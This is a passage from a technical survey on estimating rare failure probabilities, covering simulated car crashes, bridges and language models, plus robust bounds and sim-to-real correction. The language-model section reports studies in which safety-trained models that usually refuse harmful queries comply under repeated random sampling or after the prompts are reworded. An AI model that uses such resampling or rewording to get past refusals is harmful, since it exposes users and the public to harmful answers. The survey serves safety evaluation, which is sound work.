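Precision is the share of A that really fails, and recall is the share of real failures that lie in A. If P(A) is 2 × 10⁻⁴, precision is 80% and recall is 50%, then the probability of a real failure, P(T), is 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.8 / 0.5 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the labelled examples don't include some type of car crash, the measured recall won't account for it, so the estimate of P(T) could be too low.

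Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the analyst stops early. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, the chance that the running estimate ever reaches 20 times its target is at most 5%. This limits overestimates, but underestimates are usually more dangerous in safety testing.

An engineer can use a simple model to calculate which combinations of speed and distance leave a car enough room to brake. Dietrich and colleagues calculated this set for cars that brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated cars that could brake at only 3. They drew starting states uniformly from the set, and 0.845% led to a collision. This figure measures how much of the supposedly safe set is unsafe. It is not a crash rate, because speeds and distances in real traffic are not uniformly distributed.

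### Were the estimates compared with real crashes?

| Study | Where the inputs came from | What the estimates were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| O’Kelly and colleagues | Drivers imitated from videos; starting conditions chosen by hand | 1.3 million plain runs |
| Norden and colleagues | Same driver model; weather and starting conditions chosen by hand | 160,000 plain runs; how often humans took over from real systems |
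| Sinha and colleagues, racing test | The game's own track generator | 2 million plain runs |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | Recorded driving in Michigan | Plain runs; the human accident rate |
| Feng and colleagues, 2023 | Recorded human driving | 234 million plain runs |
| Kruse and colleagues, racing car | Noise assumed in the simulator | 1.05 million plain runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Handwritten digits; prompts | Reference estimates from plain sampling |
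| Dietrich and colleagues, braking test | Uniform distribution chosen by the researchers | 100 million plain runs |

None of these studies compared its estimate with the crash record of the vehicle it tested. Comparing the estimate with plain simulation runs checks only the sampling error, because both use the same simulator.

Norden and colleagues could compare their openpilot figure only with disengagement rates, which measure how often a human took control. These ranged from once an hour for openpilot to once in 11,000 miles for Waymo. Companies have no common rule for when a driver should take over, and most disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

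The 2021 Michigan study estimated that its two simulated drivers would average 513,000 and 1.54 million miles between accidents, compared with 479,000 for Americans on highways. The researchers concluded that the first was about as safe as a human and the second was safer. But neither driver exists outside the simulator. The human figure is also a national average, while the simulated traffic represents only dry roads in daylight.

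The closest match between simulated and real crashes is for human drivers. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre in simulated traffic at one roundabout, against a real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports. This is good evidence for the traffic model at that roundabout, but it does not test a simulated automated car's sensors or software. O'Kelly and colleagues also note that recordings of ordinary traffic do not show how people behave around automated cars.

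## What have they shown about language models?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) quotes a figure of about 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a kind of answer with a one-in-a-million probability would appear about 2,500 times a day.

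Testers can run a language model directly, so they don't need a simulator of it, but they do have to decide what to treat as random. If the prompt varies and the model always takes the most probable token, the failure probability is the share of prompts that lead to failure. If the prompt is fixed and the model draws its tokens at random, the failure probability is the share of answers that fail. In the second case, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate importance weights.

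### Random prompts and a single token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started with a problem small enough to check, using transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. They drew prompts from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and pieces of Python code, and sampled each token independently.

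Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each distribution to get reference probabilities. They then picked 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain Monte Carlo would produce less than one failure on average, even for the most common target.

Two of their methods are importance samplers based on exponential tilting. The model computes a number called a logit for every token, and the token with the highest logit wins. The first sampler uses gradients to estimate sᵢ(x), the average effect on the target's logit of putting token x at position i. It then changes the token probabilities at that position from fᵢ to

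gᵢ(x) ∝ fᵢ(x) e^(sᵢ(x)/T)

where a smaller T gives a stronger tilt. The positions stay independent, so this sampler copes badly with a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second sampler tilts the whole prompt by the target's actual logit and draws from the result with a Markov chain whose moves replace one token at a time.

The other two methods don't need to find a failing prompt. The model computes its logits from a list of 512 numbers, its final activations. One method records these activations for n ordinary prompts and splits each list into a part along a direction chosen for the target and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives n² artificial lists, or 4.3 billion for 65,536 prompts, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. The other method,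 the simplest, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

Both importance samplers beat the pairing method, which beat the normal curve. The normal curve was barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate for every target. The first sampler did better on the smaller models, and the Markov chain sampler did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

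Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because some failures are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate.

### How bad is an estimate of zero?

To rank the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a loss function, a number that says how bad an error is. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

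r − ln r − 1

The error measure is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates from x to ax^c + b, fitting a, b and c to the known true probabilities, so that an estimate of zero became b. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that someone using the method in practice would not have those true probabilities.

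They propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at e = 0, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes them about equally. With α = 2 and no ε, it is the Itakura–Saito loss. The last row of the table uses the ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for α = 1.5, and the last entry in that row covers true probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

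| Loss | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 to 3,400 |

They also introduced an estimator that applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations. It fits a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts and draws its samples from that distribution. Each sample's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and a sample counts as a failure if its score is at least zero.

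On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets. The pairing method avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest targets. Splitting was more accurate on average, though its errors varied more from target to target. With α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, the pairing method had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate.

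The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates. An estimate a million times too high scores about as badly as one 17 times too low. A safety team may well prefer to guess high, but it could waste most of its effort if it used estimates with errors this large to decide which failures to fix first.

The splitting estimator also has an error that more samples cannot remove. It converges on the failure probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability under real prompts. Parulekar and Liu traced some estimates for the hexadecimal prompts that were far too low to the tails of the fitted distribution. The sampler may also reach activations that no prompt could produce. The reference values are themselves uncertain for the rarest failures, since a probability of 10⁻⁹ gives only about four failures in 2³² prompts, and therefore a relative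 error of 48%.

### Random answers to a fixed prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone asks again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful queries, using a separate model to judge the answers. When the models always took the most probable token, four of the five gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the queries. With 10,000 random answers per query, those four gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the queries.

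Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate each query's rate of harmful answers with fewer samples. They sampled from an altered version of the same model that gives harmful answers more often, and chose its settings by the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Mixing some of the original model into the proposal at every token ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original can. But this caps the weights less tightly than a defensive mixture of whole runs, because each altered token can multiply the weight by up to ten if the original's share is 10%.

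The check against plain sampling also covers only fairly common failures. For a query with a failure rate of one in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and the comparison excluded queries whose sample contained none. Angell and colleagues report rates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which nothing in the study can confirm.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Every story started from the same opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. Their Markov chain cuts the current story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme readability scores. They combined samples drawn at several strengths of this tilt with some ordinary samples.

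Using about as many tokens as plain sampling (400 million), this method gave much narrower error bars in the tails and reached scores that plain sampling never produced. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of them a surprisingly high probability.

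Liu and colleagues apply splitting to partly written answers. Suppose the model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look likely to turn harmful. The method puts those ten in one group and the rest in another, then resamples each group to 500 copies. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each of their copies gets 0.00002, while each copy in the other group gets 0.00198. The model then writes a few more tokens, and the method sorts and resamples again. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

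Liu and colleagues sort the answers using the model's internal activations. Sorting them poorly raises the variance but doesn't bias the estimate, as with a poor score function in other splitting methods. The original model generates all the text, so the same answers also give an unbiased estimate for a different definition of harm. In importance sampling, by contrast, a proposal built for one kind of harm might rarely produce another.

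### From a few prompts to millions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict what would happen across all the prompts that users send. They assumed that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

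For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst in 10,000 has a probability of 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 10^(−1.69), or 2%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but doesn't count other wordings. They extrapolated at most a thousandfold, though they expect the method to work beyond that. Nobody has tested a millionfold extrapolation, which is what going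 from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones would require.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses the same forecast and finds that it is usually too high. It can be too low when the test prompts miss a rare type of prompt that often causes failures. This is another case of a missing failure region, and it can't be detected from the ten highest probabilities.

### The prompts and the judge

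Small changes in a prompt can shift the estimated failure rate by more than the sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to make the query more effective. For one query, a model's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. For another, the estimate went from zero to 14%.

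Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to prompts. They turned 200 standard normal numbers into a 40-token string, using a small second model's internal map of its vocabulary. They counted an answer of 20,000 tokens or more as a failure. The method needs only the answers, so it also works on commercial models. GPT-5.4 failed on about 1.3% of these prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 0.03%. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 3,700 runs.

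Few users would type such strings, and the result depends on which second model supplies the map. One Nvidia model failed on 55% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but on 0.9% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are meant for comparing models under a fixed test, not for estimating how often users would see the failure.

| Study | What is random | Where the prompts came from | What decided a failure |
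|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | Independent random tokens | An exact test for one token |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt; for commercial models, also the answer | Random numbers turned into tokens | Length or repetition |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer | A published set of harmful queries | A judge model |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | One story opening | Readability or probability of the text |
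| Liu and colleagues | Answer | Fixed prompts | A scoring model |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and answer | Another model | Mostly a set sentence, a keyword or a multiple-choice answer |

None of these studies drew its prompts from real users. A developer with records of past conversations could draw prompts from them, but attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working, so even a good record covers only past prompts.

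The studies closest to real harm also rely on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the harm gets rarer. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The estimate will be about 101 in a million, a hundred times too high, and more samples will make it look more certain without correcting it. Methods that steer towards high scores from the judge will mostly collect false alarms. People can correct for these by reading the flagged answers, but harmful answers that the judge passes as safe are much harder to correct for, because they are among millions that nobody reads.

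## How much does the answer depend on a correct simulator?

A judge model's false alarms bias an estimate by an amount that more samples cannot reduce, and a wrong simulator does the same. Let p̂ be the estimate, p the simulator's failure probability and p_real the real one. Then

p̂ − p_real = (p̂ − p) + (p − p_real)

The first bracket is the sampling error and the second is the model-form error. If the estimator is unbiased and one run contributes a variance of σ², the average squared error is

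σ²/N + (p − p_real)²

Only the first term contains the number of runs, N.

In the worked example, a standard normal variable has to exceed 5, and 570 runs of importance sampling give a relative error of 10%. If the real variable has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the real probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, but the estimate converges to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The model-form error, which comes from using the wrong standard deviation, is about 86 times the sampling error. A hundred times as many runs would make the reported margin ten times narrower but reduce the typical total error by less than 0.01%.

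### Three sources of model-form error

The input distribution may be wrong, for example because real earthquakes are stronger than assumed. The simulator's parameters, such as the bridge's stiffness, may be wrong. Its structure may also be wrong if it omits an effect such as soil softening during the shaking. Beck and Zuev call this last kind of error non-parametric modelling uncertainty, since no setting of the parameters would correct it.

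If the deck's swing is proportional to the shaking, then shaking that is 10% stronger, a bridge that sways 10% further, or an effect missing from the simulator that adds 10% to large swings would each multiply the failure probability p in the worked example by 9.6. The same error matters more when failure is rarer. With the threshold at 10, it would multiply p by more than 6,000.

The three sources differ in how an engineer can learn about them. Records of past earthquakes bear on the first and tests of the bridge on the second. The third is the hardest, because it includes mistakes nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

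P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones. They also mention a bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

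When the calculated probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the simulator is more likely to hide a higher true probability than a lower one. A calculated value of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. Some chance of a flaw always remains, though a second, independent argument reduces it. Two teams that write separate simulators but use the same earthquake model have not made independent arguments.

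### How much data would settle the tail?

The table compares the standard normal distribution with four alternatives. The heavy-tailed Student t distributions are scaled to have the same variance as the normal. The last column gives the number of independent measurements needed, on average, for the evidence to favour the true distribution over the standard normal by 20 to 1. Each measurement adds D to the log odds on average, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the normal, so the number is ln 20 divided by D.

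| True distribution | Probability of exceeding 5 | Ratio to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 | 310 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 400 | 320 |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 | 3,400 |
| Standard normal, but values above 5 are ten times as common | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 750,000 |

If each measurement is the strongest wind of a year, even the first two rows require three centuries of records. The first and last rows have nearly the same failure probability, but the last needs about 2,400 times as much data. A wrong standard deviation shows up in ordinary measurements, but a distribution that differs only beyond 5 can't be detected until a measurement exceeds 5. The first three numbers apply only if the analyst has thought of the right alternative.

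Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied what happens when the analyst draws inputs from the recorded data instead of choosing a formula for their distribution. They defined failure as the sum of several independent inputs passing a threshold. When the inputs are light-tailed, a sum that large usually comes from many slightly large inputs, and the data contain plenty of those. When the inputs are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from one enormous input, which the data may not contain.

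For a sum of n = 10 inputs and a failure probability p near 10⁻⁵, 1,000 measurements gave reasonable estimates with light tails. With heavy tails, 100,000 measurements still gave estimates that were far too low, and a million did about as well as 1,000 had with light tails. Huang and colleagues advise testing the data for a heavy tail first. If there is one, they recommend clearly more than n/p measurements.

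The usual error bars did not reveal the problem. The bootstrap redraws the data many times, with replacement, and repeats the estimate to measure how much it varies. For a heavy-tailed case with p near 10⁻⁵, its 95% intervals missed the true value far too often unless there were ten million measurements. Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for tails, helped in most cases, but the intervals could become less reliable with more data. In one version, the fitted formula was slightly wrong, so more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. They contained the true value in 87% of trials with 10,000 measurements, 30% with 100,000 and none with a million.

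### Averaging over the uncertainty

If the engineer can say how plausible each parameter value is, the simplest remedy is to average. Let θ stand for the uncertain parameters, π(θ) for their probability density and p(θ) for the failure probability when their values are θ. The robust failure probability is

p_robust = ∫ p(θ) π(θ) dθ

*Updating robust reliability using structural test data* (2001) introduced this for structures and used vibration tests to update π(θ), with a simple model of a single-span bridge as an example. When several parameter values fit the test data about equally well, the integral is roughly a weighted sum of the failure probabilities at those values, according to the review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025).

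Suppose the standard deviation in the worked example is equally likely to be 0.9, 1 or 1.1. The failure probabilities are then 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, and their average is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. This average is 3.5 times the probability at the central estimate, and 90% of it comes from the largest standard deviation. The robust probability therefore depends mostly on the weight the engineer gives to the worst plausible values, and that weight is usually the least certain part of π(θ).

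Calculating the failure probability averaged over θ takes hardly any extra work, because θ can be sampled along with the earthquake. But the resulting number doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the earthquakes and how much from the engineer's ignorance of θ. The difference matters to someone responsible for a thousand bridges, because bad earthquakes in different places are more or less independent, while an assumed standard deviation that is too small is too small for every bridge.

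Nested simulation keeps the two apart. An outer loop draws values of θ, and for each one an inner loop of n runs estimates p(θ). The variance of the inner estimates is then

variance of p(θ) + average of σ²(θ)/n

The first term comes from the parameters and the second from sampling. In the three-value example, with a relative error of 10% in each inner estimate, the first term corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the second to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. More inner runs would reduce only the second term.

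The drawback is that a thousand values of θ with 570 runs each, at one minute per run, take more than a year. If θ affects only the input distribution, the engineer can reuse one set of runs for every θ by recalculating the importance weights. If θ is the bridge's stiffness, changing it changes the outcomes, so the engineer has to run the simulator again for each value. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) reviews several ways to avoid the nesting and notes that methods based on extended Monte Carlo simulation and importance sampling can't handle inputs whose distribution has no assumed formula.

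### Probability boxes

Some engineers object to putting a probability on a quantity that is fixed but unknown. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) accepts the practice, either because a probability can express a degree of belief or simply because it is practical. Engineers who object can use a probability box, or p-box, which sets upper and lower limits on the input's cumulative distribution function without weighting the possibilities between them. The failure probability then becomes an interval.

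A parametric p-box fixes the distribution's formula and lets its parameters vary within ranges, so the analyst looks for the smallest and largest p(θ). In the worked example, a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.1 gives an interval from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. A distribution-free p-box allows any distribution between the two limits. For each input, the analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the lowest and highest values the limits allow at that number. The analyst then runs the simulator to search those ranges for the worst and best outcomes. The share of draws whose worst outcome is a failure is the upper limit on p, and the share whose best outcome is a failure is the lower limit.

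In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on a part with a resistance of about 50 and a load of about 20. With the parameters at their central values, p is 0.0027. They then let the mean resistance vary by 10% either way and the other parameters by 10% to 25%. The parametric p-box gave an interval for p from about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.03, and the distribution-free one was only slightly wider. They considered such an interval too wide for the analysis to be meaningful.

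Averaging over uncertain parameters, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, gave a failure probability of 0.022, eight times the central value. The 95% interval for p(θ) ran from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.16. Five measurements each of the resistance and the load changed the interval to between 0.004 and 0.24. This reduced the ratio between its ends from about seven million to 63, but the upper end rose because the five loads averaged 31, well above the assumed mean of 20.

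### Worst cases over a neighbourhood

P-boxes and averages both require a list of what could differ from the assumed model. Distributionally robust methods instead compute the largest failure probability over all distributions Q within a given distance of the assumed distribution P.

Let the distance be the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(Q, P), the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and let the radius be ρ. Suppose Q gives the failure event a probability q where P gives it p. Among all such distributions, the closest to P is the one that multiplies P's density by q/p everywhere inside the failure event and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) everywhere outside it. Any further change within either part would only add to the divergence. The divergence of this Q is

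q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The worst case is the largest q for which this is at most ρ, a condition that *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) also gives. When p and q are small, the second term is close to −q, so the worst case satisfies

q × [ln(q/p) − 1] ≈ ρ

Take p = 10⁻⁶ and a radius of ρ = 0.01. If q = 0.00157, then ln(q/p) = ln(1,570) = 7.36, and 0.00157 × (7.36 − 1) = 0.00998, which is close to ρ. The worst-case probability is therefore about 1.6 × 10⁻³, nearly 1,600 times p. A radius of 0.01 is not large, since in the worked example it only just includes the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 and the Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which have divergences of 0.0097 and 0.0092.

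The bound is so high because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is an average. A Q that makes failures 1,570 times as common changes the density enormously, but only on a tiny share of the probability, so the average barely moves. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, therefore use Rényi divergences, which also limit the higher moments of ln(Q/P). A close relative is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P. With radius c, its worst case is

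q = p + √(c p(1 − p))

For small changes to a distribution, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so c = 0.02 is the comparable radius. With that radius, the worst case for p = 10⁻⁶ is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the earlier value.

The tighter bound comes from excluding heavy tails. The chi-squared divergence of any Student t distribution from a normal one is infinite, so a chi-squared neighbourhood of the normal excludes it at any radius, whereas *What's in a ball?* (2015) notes that Kullback-Leibler neighbourhoods of light-tailed distributions can contain fairly heavy-tailed ones. Birrell and colleagues met a similar problem with 124 lithium-ion battery failure times, few of them early. The simplest bounds require Q to be at most a fixed multiple of P. That would rule out any Q under which the probability of failure before a given time shrinks more slowly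 than in the fitted model as that time approaches zero. A cautious engineer would want to check those cases. Birrell and colleagues' method lets the user choose how far the tail may depart from P.

### Wasserstein neighbourhoods

If P gives an input zero probability, every Q that allows it is infinitely far from P by the Kullback-Leibler measure. The Michigan traffic model, for example, gave zero probability to manoeuvres that nobody made during the recordings, so no Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood around it would include a model that allows them. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn P into Q, as if P were a heap of sand being reshaped. The version used here is the square root of the average squared distance that the sand travels when it is moved as efficiently as possible.

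The worst case now has a simple form. To make failure as likely as possible on a limited budget, the cheapest plan is to take the inputs closest to failure and push each just over the boundary. Let d(x) be the distance from input x to the failure event and δ the radius. The plan moves every input within some margin u, where u uses up the budget:

average of d(x)², counting only inputs with d(x) ≤ u, = δ²

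The worst-case probability is the probability under P of being within u of failure, which is the ordinary failure probability of a larger failure event.

In the worked example, changing the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.1. With that radius, u is 2.21, so every value above 2.79 counts as a failure and the worst-case failure probability is 2.7 × 10⁻³. Moving the threshold from 5 to 10 would reduce p from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, but it would reduce the worst case only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

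The larger event may still be rare, so estimating its probability needs special sampling. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, adapted importance sampling to it, for normal inputs and a convex failure event whose nearest point lies at a distance r along the first input:

1. Draw N values of an exponential variable y with mean 1, and N ordinary values for all inputs except the first.
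2. For a trial margin u, set the first input to (r − u) + y/(r − u), and calculate the importance weights and each sample's distance to the failure event.
3. Adjust u until the weighted average of the squared distances, for samples within u of failure, equals δ².
4. Add up the weights of the samples within u of failure and divide by N.

The search for u reuses the same random numbers for every trial margin, so it needs no new samples. Ahn and colleagues proved that the relative error approaches zero as r grows. In a test with two inputs and ten million samples, the 95% margin of error for the rarest event was 0.04%, compared with 20% for plain Monte Carlo.

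That precision concerns the sampling error of the bound. The bound was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, while the failure probability under P works out to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a radius of only 0.001 raised the answer by a factor of about 360. The same radius less than doubled the answer for the most common event in the test. The method also needs the distance from each sample to the failure event. This distance is easy to find for a formula, but each one would take many runs of a bridge simulator. And a bridge that can fail by swaying too far in either direction does not have a convex failure event.

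### Are the bounds too loose to use?

Many engineers will find a bound 1,600 times the estimate useless. The bound also changes little compared with p when the design improves. If a stronger bridge reduces p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, the worst case at a radius of 0.01 falls only from 1.6 × 10⁻³ to 0.8 × 10⁻³. The result then depends much more on the chosen radius than on the bridge. Li and colleagues make a milder version of this complaint about p-boxes. They accept a wide interval for checking whether an existing structure is safe enough, but consider its upper end too conservative for designing a new one.

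Defenders can reply that the bound is exact. Some distribution in the neighbourhood has that failure probability, and 300 measurements from it would contain no failure about 62% of the time. If the data can't exclude a distribution, a narrower bound requires an assumption.

The assumption is often a good one, though. The worst-case Q makes earthquakes that just break the bridge 1,570 times as common and those that almost break it slightly rarer. There is no physical reason for the frequency of real earthquakes to jump at the point where one particular bridge fails. An engineer who rules out such distributions is using knowledge that isn't built into the neighbourhood. Direct evidence about failures also helps, and *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) obtains less conservative bounds by modelling the probabilities of rare events explicitly. About 1,900 real trials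 without a failure would exclude a failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³, whatever the input distribution.

The calculation is more useful when the engineer starts with the highest acceptable failure probability and works out which radius would allow it. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the limit is 10⁻⁵, the radius is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Ruling out the worst distribution at that distance would take about 210,000 measurements. An engineer with 50 years of records can then report that the claim "below one in 100,000" depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

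### Reporting both errors

In *Analysis of Structural Reliability under Model and Statistical Uncertainties*, Der Kiureghian (2001) derives a point estimate, a predictive estimate that averages over the parameters, and bounds, all for the same structure. A similar report for the worked example could look as follows, with both radii just large enough to include a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Result | Failure probability |
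|---|---|
| Simulator as it stands, 57,000 runs | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% margin of 2% |
| Average over standard deviations of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Range over the same standard deviations | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Student t tail with 10 degrees of freedom | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Worst case, Kullback-Leibler radius 0.01 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Worst case, Wasserstein radius 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Extra allowance for a serious mistake in the simulator | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

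The last row uses the two one-in-a-thousand guesses from Ord and colleagues' example. These are only guesses, but leaving the row out would be the same as guessing that its value is zero.

Only the 2% in the first row is sampling error. Since the range in the third row covers a factor of 200, the first 570 runs were enough, and the other 56,430 would have been more useful with different tails, different stiffnesses or a second simulator. To compare two similar designs, the engineer should calculate every row for both. Errors that the designs share will partly cancel, which is also why codes can use notional probabilities. For a claim that a real failure probability is below one in a million, the second row already reaches that limit, even without a change in the shape of the tail.

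## Can real-world tests correct a simulated probability?

Worst-case bounds that use no real data are often too loose to be useful, and more simulation cannot tighten them. Real trials measure the model-form error directly, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Several methods therefore combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Most of these methods come from robotics, where the aim is usually to estimate an average score or a success rate such as 70%, and they work less well when failures are rare.

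### Assuming a limit on the gap

The simplest method needs no real trials. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulator's by at most a known amount α:

p_real ≤ p + α

The upper bound on p_real is then the usual upper bound on p, plus α. For example, three million simulated runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. If α is 0.001, the bound on p_real is 0.001001, and nearly all of it comes from the assumed value of α.

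Vincent and colleagues tried values of α up to 0.15 on a simulated walking robot and acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult. To support a claim of one in a million, α must be below one in a million, and that is about as hard to justify as the claim itself.

### Measuring the gap with paired trials

SureSim, a method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimates the gap from real trials. The tester runs the robot on n real tasks, recreates each of them in the simulator, and simulates N further tasks that nobody tries in reality. If y is a real score and s a simulated one, then

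estimate = (average of s over the N extra tasks) + (average of y − s over the n pairs)

The second average corrects the simulator's bias, so the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. But the method assumes that all the tasks are independent draws from the conditions the robot will face, and that scores lie between known limits.

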